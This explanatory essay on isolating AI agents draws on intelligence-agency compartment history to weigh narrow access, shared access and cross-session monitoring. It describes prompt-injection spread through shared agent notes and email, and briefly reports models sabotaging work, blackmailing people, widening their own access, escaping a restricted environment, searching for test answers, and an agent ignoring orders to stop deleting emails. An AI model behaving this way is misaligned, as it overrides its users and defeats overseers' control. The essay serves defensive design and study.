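# Compartmentalizing AI Agents and Detecting Problems

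## How access is divided among people and among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An organization that runs many agents has to decide how much of its information each agent may read. That choice affects how much damage a single agent can do and whether anyone notices when something is going wrong.

Suppose a company runs ten agents. The one that pays invoices notices that a supplier has changed its bank details. The one that manages staff accounts gets a password reset request from an employee who is on leave. The one that maintains the company's code finds a new script that copies the customer list every night. The other seven each notice something similar. Suppliers do change banks, and people on leave do forget passwords, so every agent carries on with its work. Someone who saw all ten observations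 together would probably investigate. But the company gave each agent only the files its job required, because an agent that can read everything can also leak everything. The company has to weigh that risk against the risk of missing problems that are visible only when the observations are combined.

US intelligence agencies have had to decide how widely to share information for decades. Spies and leakers have exploited access that was too broad, while clues to the attacks of September 11, 2001 were split among the files of separate agencies. Much of the vocabulary for dividing information comes from these agencies.

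### Clearances, compartments and need-to-know

A security clearance makes someone eligible to receive secrets up to a certain level, but does not by itself give them access to those secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that an agency investigates a person's background, judges whether the person is trustworthy, and, if so, grants eligibility at one of three levels. The levels reflect how much a disclosure would harm national security, from "damage" for confidential information to "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019, nearly 1.4 million of them at top secret. Some had no access to classified material because their work did not yet require it.

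The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set three conditions for opening a classified file: a finding that the person is eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know. Need-to-know limits people to the information their task requires, so officials had to determine that the recipient required that specific information to carry out, or help with, a lawful government function. The rule applies even to people in high office, including members of Congress, who need no clearance.

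A compartment is a body of information that only named people or AI agents may read. The best-known American example is Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) defines SCI as intelligence that concerns or is derived from sources, methods or analytical processes, and that agencies must protect within formal access control systems. ClearanceJobs' *Upgrading to SCI Access* (2026), a guide for clearance holders, explains that SCI is a separate authorization, not the fourth level above top secret that people often take it for. It adds that someone generally gets SCI access in addition to top secret eligibility, and only when their duties require it.

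*A Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA*, an internal CIA study from 1977, describes how compartments worked day to day. Each compartment had a codeword, an initiation briefing and its own list of approved people. In one family of compartments, the general approval did not admit an officer to any of the subcompartments, and an officer whose work involved all of them would have needed about half a dozen more approvals. Some compartments were large. About 86% of CIA employees had approval for communications intelligence, and 60% for the compartment that held aerial and satellite photography. But it was hard to find anyone who had approval for every compartment, or who even knew that they all existed.

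According to the CIA's *Sensitive Compartmented Information*, far more people must know about a modern technical collection system than about a human informant, since engineers must design and build the system, operators must run it, and analysts must work through what it collects. Agencies could no longer keep such a secret among a handful of people, which is one reason they controlled who learned which part.

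Need-to-know also limits what any one person can give away when vetting fails. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Intelligence Information* notes that very few foreign agents get through a background investigation undetected. Far more often, an employee who was cleared honestly later takes a bribe, falls out with a supervisor, or comes to oppose a policy, and starts passing secrets. Other employees are merely careless.

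The same report describes a paradox. Intelligence has value only if it reaches people who can use it, but every additional reader raises the risk of losing it. This is why there is an opposing rule, need-to-share, under which information goes to everyone who might use it unless there is a reason to withhold it. The 2009 order restricted access to people with a need-to-know, but it also directed agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to those who met the conditions.

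One of its lesser provisions comes close to the problem of the ten agents. Items that were individually unclassified could be classified as a collection if together they revealed a relationship that none of them revealed alone. The concern was that a hostile reader could assemble the pieces. A defender can do the same with warning signs, which are observations that are weak evidence of a problem alone and stronger evidence together, but only if someone has several of them at once.

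### What an AI agent can see

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model turns its output into actions and the results into new input. The agent's context is everything it can read during the loop: its instructions, the files it opens, messages, tool results and its own notes. A session is one run of the loop, from the instructions to the last action. A transcript is the record of a session, and may or may not include the agent's written reasoning.

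Compartments for AI agents can in principle be much tighter than compartments for people. An employee who wasn't invited to a meeting may still hear about it over lunch, but an agent can't take a fact into account if it is missing from the agent's context and none of its tools can fetch it. Contexts are also finite. When one fills up, the software typically summarizes the older material, which loses details.

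Some isolation therefore happens without anyone choosing it. The CIA study described the same thing among people. It listed "bureaucratic" compartmentation, which grows by accident out of the way offices are organized, alongside formal codeword systems and informal need-to-know. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that none of the agents it examined had a deliberate policy for keeping one task's information apart from another's, though condensing the context sometimes had that effect. The paper contrasts these agents with an ordinary computer, where one program cannot read another's memory. It proposes a similar separation for agents, in which each use of a tool would get only the data it needs, with explicit channels in and out.

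### Four ways to isolate an agent

An organization can limit **what an agent reads**, often by having a lead agent hand subtasks to helpers that start with fresh contexts. For example, a lead asked to organize a conference might send one helper to compare venues and another to price flights. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, such helpers work in their own contexts and return their results to the lead. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) studied a setup in which a helper began with a single message from the lead. The helper could not see the original request, the lead's reasoning or the other helpers' results unless the lead pasted them in, and there was no shared memory or message board where it could look them up. The helper comparing venues might never learn what the conference was about. Separate contexts can also serve purposes other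 than security. Anthropic's documentation recommends helpers partly because they keep the lead's context uncluttered.

It can also limit **which tools and credentials an agent holds**. Credentials are passwords or keys that let a program act in someone's name. A bookkeeping agent might be able to read the company's accounts but not make payments. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a desktop example, Claude Cowork, which gives the agent access to a folder the user picks. The user can make the folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletion. Passwords stay outside the sealed virtual machine where the agent's code runs. Anthropic reasons that a password can't be stolen from the virtual machine if it never enters it, whether by the user, the model or an outside attacker.

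Agents also differ in their **memory between sessions**. A customer service agent that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones cannot carry one customer's details into the next. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, the files it works with last only for that session. Many other agents keep notes between sessions, and Anthropic warns that if an attacker plants text in those notes, the text will load again each time the agent starts. Wiping the notes removes that danger, but it also prevents the agent from noticing that an odd request resembles one from an earlier session.

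Finally, a system can limit **whom an agent can message**. A travel-booking agent might ask the calendar agent directly whether Thursday is free, or it might have to go through the lead agent. Claude Code offers both arrangements. Helpers normally report to the agent that created them, but the lead can also name its helpers so that they can write to each other. Sessions that a user starts in the background and follows from one screen report only to that user. Members of an "agent team" write to each other freely and may share a task list, but each keeps its own context.

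An AI agent can have broad access of one kind and little of another. An auditing agent could read every file in a company but have no credentials to change them, while a payments agent could move large sums but read almost nothing. Calling either agent "isolated" is of little use without specifying which kind of access is restricted.

### Who might notice a problem

How isolation affects the detection of problems depends on who might notice them. The worker agent, which does the task, needs enough context to know what is normal before it can recognize that something is odd. For example, it can notice that bank details have changed only if it can see the old ones. A narrow context therefore makes it harder for the worker to notice problems, even if no other agent is involved.

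Another working agent may have the fact that would solve the invoice agent's puzzle. However perceptive the two agents are, though, it can help only if something connects them, such as a message, a shared folder or a result that one passes to the other.

A monitor is a model, program or human reviewer that reads what worker agents do and flags possible problems. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a similar team of agents that investigates security alerts: a Director runs the investigation, specialist Experts gather evidence, and a Critic reviews. The limits on workers don't have to apply to the monitor. The company in the example could isolate its ten agents from each other completely and still send all ten transcripts to one place. Even then, a monitor that reads one transcript at a time will see the changed bank details and very likely let them pass, much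 as the invoice agent did. A cross-session monitor compares or combines evidence from many sessions, so it could connect the bank details with the password reset and the script.

Isolating an agent sometimes blocks monitoring by accident. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their usual detection software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork. Anthropic answered that the virtual machine containing the agent also blocked the software: "Isolation reduces visibility." Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

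An experiment in which isolated workers miss a pattern does not show that a monitor would also have missed it, and a monitor's success does not show that the workers could have found the pattern without it. These errors are common in arguments about compartments.

### What counts as a problem

The simplest kind of problem is an error. The AI Accelerator Institute's *How to control AI agents before they control you* describes an agent that began deleting a user's emails in bulk after she connected it to her real inbox. It ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer and kill the program. According to the article, the error occurred because the sudden increase in email forced the agent's context to be condensed.

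An agent can also be hijacked through prompt injection. Attackers plant instructions in a web page, document or code repository, and the agent reads them while working and follows them as though they came from its user. A hijacked agent can't be relied on to report the attack, because it may treat the planted text as part of its task.

Deliberate misconduct by the agent is the most disputed kind. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues that government agencies should treat AI models as potential insiders, meaning people or agents that do harm, on purpose or not, through access they were properly given. Apollo notes that models in research settings have sabotaged work, blackmailed people and covertly tried to widen their own access, but cautions that behavior in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry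 over to ordinary use. A Lawfare article that also approaches AI models through counterintelligence points out a limit to the comparison with human insiders, which is that models do not betray anyone for money or ideology, motives that investigators know to look for in people.

Error and misconduct can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic reports that its models have broken out of a restricted environment to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Nobody asked the models to do either, but they were in some sense trying to do their job. The distinction still matters for detection, because an agent that has made a mistake usually has no reason to hide it.

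The last kind of problem is misconduct by the people an agent works for. A manager who is stealing from the company might tell an agent to split payments so that each falls below the sum that triggers an audit. The agent has made no error, and no outsider has interfered with it. The worker agent may be the best witness to the theft, but the manager may be the person who reads its reports.

### Three positions

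Advocates of narrow access would give each agent only what its task requires, so that an agent that goes wrong can do little harm. Others would let agents see one another's work unless there is a reason to withhold it, because the agent that could recognize a problem may be one that nobody thought to inform. A third approach would give the working agents narrow access and reserve wide access for a monitor, which reads all the sessions and does none of the work.

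## The case for narrow access

Since the 1930s, foreign agents have penetrated every US agency involved in national security except the Coast Guard, according to testimony in *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). Courts convicted eighty government and contractor employees of espionage between 1982 and 1999. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, chaired by the former FBI and CIA director William Webster, concluded that nobody could eliminate espionage. It aimed instead to reduce the harm a traitor can do and to shorten the time between betrayal and discovery.

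Narrow access serves the first aim. An organization that can't tell which of its people will go wrong can still limit what each of them could give away. Even if 999 employees in a thousand are honest, the organization doesn't know which one isn't, and the same limits contain the damage from honest people who are careless or deceived. The argument is strongest where harm is permanent, as when a hostile government learns an informant's name and may have the informant killed.

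### What two spies could read

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes what one CIA officer could read during nine years of spying. Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985. He was then head of the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, where he checked whether Soviet informants were genuine and whether anyone had exposed them. The post gave him access to every CIA operation worldwide that involved Soviet intelligence officers. That June he carried five to seven pounds of messages out of headquarters and gave them to a Soviet embassy official. The messages identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The CIA lost almost all its Soviet informants in this period, and the Soviet Union executed ten of them.

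Ames didn't have to break the need-to-know rule to do this, because his job was to review all the cases. Investigators later counted 198 CIA employees who had access to the cases lost in 1985 and 1986. The rule offers little protection when someone's job requires access to everything. To limit what Ames knew, the CIA would have had to divide his job, perhaps by having several officers each review a few informants, and none of them could then have compared all the cases.

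His later access is harder to justify. After three years in Rome he returned to headquarters, where he sat on a promotion panel and so learned the identities of every operations officer at one grade. In 1990 he moved to the Counterintelligence Center, whose managers already knew of doubts about him. There he could read data on almost every double agent operation the United States controlled. The CIA's Inspector General, quoted by the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, found that Ames was surprised to see double agent cases when he signed on to the computer.

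His last post, in the Counternarcotics Center, was the first chosen with the suspicions in mind, but nobody restricted what he could open on his computer. FBI agents searched his office in June 1993 and found about 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his duties. A few months later, with the FBI already watching him, a change to the CIA's computer system gave him access to even more.

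The Senate committee recommended that the CIA review and limit the access of anyone under suspicion, prevent employees from copying classified files onto disks, and bring back random searches at the exits. It also wanted employees to report any colleague who sought information without an apparent reason. Congress also passed counterintelligence laws that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Oversight over Intelligence Activities* (1995) calls the most significant Congress had ever enacted.

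Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001, had access to files that his work did not require. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes how he spent hours in a room of closed files in New York while assigned to a criminal squad. He read Soviet espionage cases there and worked out who some of the FBI's main Soviet sources were. From 1995 he had a liaison job at the State Department that took up at most a few hours a day. The FBI gave him a computer connected to its case database, which let him open thousands of classified documents that he had no need to know about.

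In 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's search for a spy for Russia. He was the spy, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, and Hanssen found the officer's name within a day. The FBI had not meant to put documents from that investigation in the database, but staff had uploaded many of them by mistake.

Hanssen passed on an estimated 26 diskettes and 6,000 pages. Senser (2002), the FBI's security chief, told the Senate that Hanssen had not needed to hack into the system, because his "legitimate" permissions were enough. Hanssen did once break into his colleagues' hard drives, then reported it to his managers to demonstrate poor security. But he thought his spying took little skill: "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system."

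The FBI responded to his arrest with a new Security Division, polygraph tests and more auditing of computer use. It made mixed progress on restricting access. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, managers removed some restrictions from the same database because those restrictions had slowed the investigation, essentially without consulting the FBI's security staff. In 2003 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that every counterintelligence agent at headquarters could still access every case in their division.

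### Leaks from shared networks

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. She studied threats around Baghdad, but the classified network she used also carried diplomatic cables from American embassies worldwide. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, more than 250,000 of those cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department then took its cable database off the network, and the military restricted copying to removable disks. In 2011 the Obama administration ordered agencies that handle classified information to set up programs to detect insider threats.

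Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had worked as a systems administrator, a job that often gives people access to files unrelated to their own work. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that he took about 1.5 million documents, a figure his defenders dispute. It also found that he had used his administrator's access to search colleagues' drives. After he went public in 2013, the NSA began to require two people for some actions that an administrator could previously take alone. The committee concluded in 2016 that the NSA and other agencies still had not done enough to prevent another leak of that size.

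Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. In 2022, he began sharing classified information on Discord, a chat service. According to the Air Force Inspector General's 2023 report, the unit had been giving its support staff intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings contained more classified detail than they needed for that, and made it harder to question whether someone had a need to know.

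Several people in the unit noticed that something was wrong. In September 2022 one saw Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence. In October he asked suspiciously specific questions at a briefing, and his superiors told him to stop looking into intelligence that wasn't part of his job. He was seen doing it again in January 2023. The Inspector General found that supervisors and others in the unit knew of as many as four such incidents, but that most knew only part of what had happened. A smaller group knew more and withheld details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. A full report from any of them would probably have ended the leak months earlier. The Air Force disciplined fifteen people.

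Teixeira could do his damage because his access as a repairman included the contents of the system he repaired. In that respect, his case supports narrow access as clearly as Snowden's does. But the warning signs about him were scattered among several people, and stricter compartments would not have brought them together.

### Did compartments limit the damage?

The cases so far show the damage insiders did with wide access. They don't prove that narrower access would have reduced it, since an insider who can't reach one file may look for another. Ames asked several times for posts with better access to Soviet cases. Cases in which insiders ran into limits on their access are more useful evidence.

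The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and told him about certain operations in the Soviet Union to prepare him for a posting in Moscow. It dismissed him in 1983 after a troubling polygraph test, and he went to the KGB. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that by mid-1988, CIA investigators had counted 16 recruited agents betrayed in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known details about seven more, but he could not have known anything about the other six.

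The limit on Howard's knowledge protected those six from him, and it meant the CIA could tell that he did not explain all of its losses. If he had been able to read every Soviet case, his defection would have accounted for every loss, and the CIA would have had far less reason to look for Ames.

The FBI had no such advantage. In 1986 it learned that the Soviet Union had arrested two KGB officers, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, who were its most important Soviet sources. Ames and Hanssen had both betrayed them. A task force tried to list the FBI employees who had known about the two men but could not, because so many people had ignored the need-to-know rule and the FBI had tracked its documents so poorly. It therefore investigated none of them, and in 1987 reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. So narrow access can also help with the commission's second aim,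 if someone records who was given access.

In January 1986, in the middle of the crisis, the CIA's Soviet division also took what the Senate committee calls "draconian measures", which included sharply cutting the number of people who could read about new informants. The new cases appeared to survive. This may be evidence for compartments, but Ames's change of job could explain part or all of the improvement, since he had started full-time language training in October 1985 and left for Rome in July 1986. The apparent success also seems to have led some officials to conclude that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a threat, even though Ames was still passing secrets to the KGB.

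Ames provided some of the most direct evidence for narrow access. In 1992, from his post in counternarcotics, he wrote to his Russian contacts, "My lack of access frustrates me," and explained that he had to work harder to get material for them. By then he was also leaving packages at hidden sites, where he could pass less than he had in person in Rome. But he described his lack of access as a separate problem, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

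The hunt for Ames shows that narrow access can also delay detection. The CIA gave the hunt to a team of four in 1986, partly because a small team was less likely to alert a spy. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. The one investigator on the case checked Ames's finances, left for a two-month training course, and then had to follow other leads. Nobody took over while he was away. In April 1991 a co-worker told background investigators that he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy. The polygraph examiner who tested Ames that month never received the results of the background check. The team did not formally brief FBI headquarters until 1993, and the FBI arrested Ames in February 1994.

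An advocate of narrow access can fairly reply that the CIA could have limited what Ames read while letting investigators read everything about him. Instead, Ames kept finding new files, and the people who were supposed to catch him often didn't have one another's files.

Two spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, allow a more direct comparison. Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass both arrived in 1944 and gave secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs was a theoretical physicist who worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core from all sides. He could also attend the laboratory's colloquium, where scientists discussed one another's problems. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted on more open discussion than the Army wanted. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including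 its dimensions.

Greenglass was an Army machinist whose shop made parts for experiments with explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inward. Machinists could do this work without learning how the whole bomb fitted together. Greenglass gave the Soviets rough sketches of the lens molds and later a crude account of the bomb, some of it assembled from conversations he had heard.

Fuchs gave away far more than Greenglass, and he had far more access. But he was also one of the laboratory's ablest theorists, while Greenglass had little scientific education, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference was due to access and how much to expertise. Fuchs would probably have inferred a good deal about the bomb from Greenglass's drawings alone, and Greenglass might have misunderstood much of what he heard if he had attended the colloquium.

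Limits on access are more important for AI agents than for human workers, because a company may use the same model to pay invoices and to design products. The company can't rely on the agent that pays invoices being unable to understand its design secrets. The agent's expertise may also let it infer more from the few documents it does see.

### Least privilege for AI agents

Computer security's version of need-to-know is called least privilege. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. The principle covers actions as well as information. For example, an agent that pays invoices might read incoming invoices and the list of approved suppliers, and prepare payments up to a certain sum, but it could not change a supplier's bank details or open personnel files. Someone who hijacked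 it might get it to pay a false invoice, but could not use it to steal the payroll.

Scale is part of the case for limiting AI agents' access. Apollo Research, which counts Hanssen, Manning and Snowden among the precedents for AI insiders, notes that AI models now run on the US military's classified networks. GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users, and staff can create agents on it that handle some of the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Apollo recommends testing models under adversarial conditions, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both. Least privilege is one such control because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the model's intentions correctly.

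Narrow access may also be easier to apply to agents than to people. Ames held his counterintelligence post for two years and could read its files throughout. An agent can receive access for a single task and lose it when the task ends, so the agent paying Tuesday's invoices never sees Monday's. It is also easier to act on a suspicion about an agent. In 1990 the CIA's investigators worried that Ames would realize they suspected him if his superiors kept limiting his access. A company that distrusts an agent can start a new session with fewer permissions, and an agent without notes from earlier sessions cannot tell that anything has changed.

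It is hard to decide how much access a task requires. A programming agent that has to fix an unexplained fault may need to look almost anywhere in the code, much as Ames's job gave him a reason to look at every informant. People who set up agents also have an incentive to grant broad access, because an agent with too little stops and asks for help instead of getting on with the work. The FBI's managers also chose broad access when they opened their database after September 11.

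Narrow access can also limit the spread of prompt injection among AI agents. Planted text can make any agent that reads it work for the attacker, and it can do harm again each time one agent passes it to another. This has no close parallel among spies, since reading one of Ames's memos did not make a CIA officer start working for the KGB.

Suppose a company's research agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address. The research agent cannot access the list, but it copies the passage into a notes file that the whole team of agents shares. The sales agent, which can access the list, later reads the notes and mistakes the passage for an instruction from the company, so the attacker has reached the sales agent without contacting it directly.

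In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a self-spreading version in a test environment with AI email assistants. They wrote an email containing text that caused an assistant to reveal private data and copy the text into its reply. The assistant that received the reply stored it with its other messages. When that assistant later retrieved the text to help write an email, it could infect another assistant.

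Separate contexts would have protected the sales agent, because it would never have opened the research agent's notes. But agents that work together have to exchange something, and the remaining protection depends on what they exchange. If the research agent can send only a supplier's number and a price, it has no room to include an instruction, whereas a written summary may still contain the hostile text. A lead agent that briefs all the others is particularly dangerous, since one compromised message from it can reach the whole team. And if every agent is a copy of one model, hostile text that works on the first may well work on the rest.

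### Keeping reviewers apart

The second argument for narrow access is that people and AI models may judge some things better when they know less. This would hold even if no agent ever misbehaved. An editor who has read all the research behind an article can easily miss that the article never explains that research. Medical researchers don't tell doctors or patients who is receiving the real drug, and some academic journals hide authors' names from reviewers.

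*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this idea to a team of AI agents that writes documents. The team includes a Composer, a Corroborator and a Critic. The Composer writes a draft from a set of sources, and can also read the assignment and the feedback on earlier drafts. The Corroborator reads the draft, the assignment and the sources, and rejects the draft if it finds a claim that the sources don't support. The Critic reads only the draft and the assignment. It scores the draft from 0 to 100 on its chance of acceptance at a reputable journal, and normally sends it back if the score is below 85.

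Waites withheld the sources from the Critic so that it would judge whether the text was convincing on its own. A reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. The limit doesn't depend on the Critic's cooperation because none of its tools can retrieve the sources.

Waites ran 474 writing tasks through the system at an average cost of 29 cents each, and 69% were completed. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and classed 52% as fabricated. In the 98 projects with complete scores, quality rose by an average of 79% between the first and last drafts, and projects took an average of 4.3 rounds.

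In one task, the Composer had to write a literature review from search results that contained little more than titles, authors and short excerpts. It first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. Two rounds later it produced an honest list of the papers, and the Critic gave it 28 points because it wasn't a review. Although nobody had told it to refuse, the Composer then declined to invent a synthesis and proposed four alternatives, and its score rose to 85.

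These results are weaker evidence than they may appear. A document counted as "fabricated" if it contained at least one claim that the sources didn't support, and some of those claims were true. The Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own features, including some that existed but were undocumented. Deciding by coin toss would also have produced a nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, so the split is not the sign of real checking that Waites takes it to be. To find out how often the Corroborator was right, someone would have to check its verdicts independently.

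The 79% has a similar problem, because the Composer revised each draft in response to the Critic's comments, and the Critic then scored the revision. A project normally finished only once its score reached 85, so some increase was almost guaranteed. The drafts may have improved, but no outside reader scored them.

The study also had no control group, so it does not show whether separating the roles or blocking the Critic's access to the sources helped. Waites acknowledges this and proposes comparing the team with a single agent that does all the writing and checking, to test the separate roles, and with a team whose Critic has access to the sources but is told not to use them, to test the blocked access. All the agents also used models from one family, Claude 4.5, so the reviewers may have shared some of the Composer's blind spots.

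The agents described in the paper also drafted it under Waites's direction, as he discloses at the start, and some of the tasks he counted were part of that work. This particularly affects the story of the refusal, because the system had been reading theories about how institutions encourage honesty, which may have taught the Composer what a good refusal should look like. Waites mentions an earlier case in which an agent moved toward refusal without having read such theories, but he doesn't claim that the two cases settle the cause.

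Even if controlled tests confirmed the results, they would support narrow access only for the Critic, the one agent that benefited from seeing less. Limiting its access was safe because another reviewer had already seen more. The Corroborator could catch an invented claim only because it could read every source the Composer used.

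## The case for wide access

Many problems, like the Composer's invented claims, are visible only to someone who can compare two pieces of information. For example, a bank clerk might see a large withdrawal from an elderly customer's account, while a nurse across town knows that the customer has been unconscious since Tuesday. Neither has seen a theft, so neither is at fault for not reporting one.

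Need-to-know requires someone to decide in advance which facts each person will need. This is possible for routine work, since whoever pays the invoices needs to see them. It is much harder for detecting problems, because the importance of one fact may depend on another that nobody making the decision has seen. For example, a bank has no reason to ask for a hospital's patient list, and the hospital would rightly refuse if it did. Advocates of wide access therefore prefer need-to-share, since the people who hold a fact often lack the information to judge who else needs it.

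### What the FBI and CIA knew before September 11

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's group, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Several parts of the US government had already come across pieces of the plot. Two investigations traced who had each piece and what they did with it: the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its 2004 report, and the Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004).

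The CIA knew about two of the hijackers twenty months before the September 11 attacks. In January 2000 it followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda suspects in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. In March it learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had also attended, had since flown to Los Angeles. In January 2001 an informant who worked with both the CIA and the FBI identified a man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the American destroyer USS Cole three months earlier.

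The FBI was investigating the Cole bombing and was the agency that could look for suspects inside the United States. But the Justice Department Inspector General found that the CIA passed on none of these three facts until August 2001. Some FBI employees worked inside the CIA's bin Laden unit and could read its cables. One of them drafted a message in January 2000 to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa, but he needed the CIA's approval to send it. According to a note on the draft, a deputy chief of the unit wanted it held. The FBI employee asked about it eight days later, without success. None of the people interviewed afterwards could remember the message or why it was never sent.

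The CIA did tell two FBI employees about the Kuala Lumpur meeting itself. The FBI's only records of that conversation were an email, a briefing for its director and a handwritten note in someone's calendar. Agents who became interested in the meeting a year later could not search for any of them.

The news about Khallad was lost in another way, through editing. Before the CIA shared intelligence with other agencies, its editors removed details about sources and methods from the internal cables, and other facts sometimes disappeared too. Khallad's name appeared in an internal cable but not in the edited reports. FBI agents assumed that the reports contained everything of substance, and nothing in them indicated that a fact was missing, so the agents never asked to read the cables.

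In June 2001 a CIA analyst and two FBI analysts met the New York agents working on the Cole case. One of the FBI analysts showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why anyone had taken them. The CIA analyst knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. He volunteered none of it and later explained that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst with the photographs had found intelligence reports that would have made the agents much more interested in Mihdhar, but the reports came with restrictions on sharing them with criminal investigators. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on July 4.

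Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, had meanwhile noticed that an unusual number of the people he and his colleagues were investigating had studied aviation in Arizona. On July 10 he wrote a memo suggesting that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools. He asked headquarters to contact the schools, consider collecting visa information on their students, and find out whether other intelligence agencies had seen anything similar. Williams was thinking of bombs or sabotage, not suicide pilots. He knew of no specific threat, so he marked the memo "routine".

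He addressed it to eight people, and three of them read it before the attacks. The FBI's computer system didn't alert employees to documents with their names on them. One of the three, an analyst in the FBI's bin Laden unit, meant to research the theory when she had time, but her unit was handling dozens of leads a day on the Cole bombing alone, and she never got back to it.

On August 15 a flight school near Minneapolis called the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience and had paid in cash to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Agents arrested him the next day for overstaying his permitted time in the country. They also wanted to search his laptop under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required evidence that he was working for a foreign power, a term that includes terrorist groups. FBI headquarters thought the evidence was too weak. When a headquarters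 agent complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people "spun up", a Minneapolis supervisor replied that he was doing exactly that, to stop someone from "taking a plane and crashing into the World Trade Center."

Nobody in Minneapolis had seen Williams's memo. But an analyst at headquarters who was working on the Moussaoui case found it on August 22, while searching the FBI's files for a Chechen rebel leader Moussaoui might have known. She printed it and told nobody. One of the FBI's lawyers recalled asking her whether the FBI had any sign that someone was sending people to the United States for flight training. The four lawyers who had advised on the case later told the Justice Department Inspector General that they didn't think the memo would have been enough for a warrant, but three said they would have responded differently if they had seen it.

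The analyst's case doesn't support wide access well, because she had both facts and didn't connect them. The lawyer's case supports it better, because she had already thought of the right question and would have learned from the memo that an agent in Phoenix was asking it too.

Ahmed Ressam, who had planned to bomb Los Angeles International Airport, could also have helped. He was cooperating with investigators by 2001, but the FBI learned only after the attacks that he recognized Moussaoui from al-Qaeda's training camps in Afghanistan. The 9/11 Commission concluded that Ressam's identification would have ended the argument over the warrant.

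By August, senior officials had received months of reports that al-Qaeda was planning something enormous. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, received a briefing about Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it the FBI's case and saw no link to al-Qaeda. The commission found that none of the people working on Moussaoui or the two hijackers connected their case to the threat reports that were alarming their superiors.

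Better sharing would not necessarily have stopped the attacks. The commission did not believe that quick action on Williams's memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. Even with an earlier start, the FBI would have needed luck to find Mihdhar and Hazmi in time. But both men had used their real names in the United States, and for part of 2000 they had lived in San Diego with an FBI informant. The commission thought that simply detaining them might have derailed the attacks.

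### The wall

One barrier inside the FBI was known as "the wall". A warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act doesn't require evidence of a crime, so prosecutors might be tempted to use one when they couldn't get an ordinary criminal warrant. To prevent this, the Justice Department restricted what intelligence investigators could share with criminal investigators. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, blamed the failures of 2001 on memos the department issued in 1995. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a study by the commission's staff called this an oversimplification.

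The wall did most of its damage in the last two weeks. On August 21 an FBI analyst working at the CIA, who had been reviewing the Kuala Lumpur cables in her spare time, found the one about Hazmi's flight. She saw its importance at once, and the immigration service soon confirmed that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. FBI headquarters asked the New York office to find him, and an experienced agent from the Cole case wanted to help. He protested in writing that "someday someone will die" after an analyst at headquarters told him that the wall kept criminal investigators like him out of the search and that he should destroy his copy of the request.

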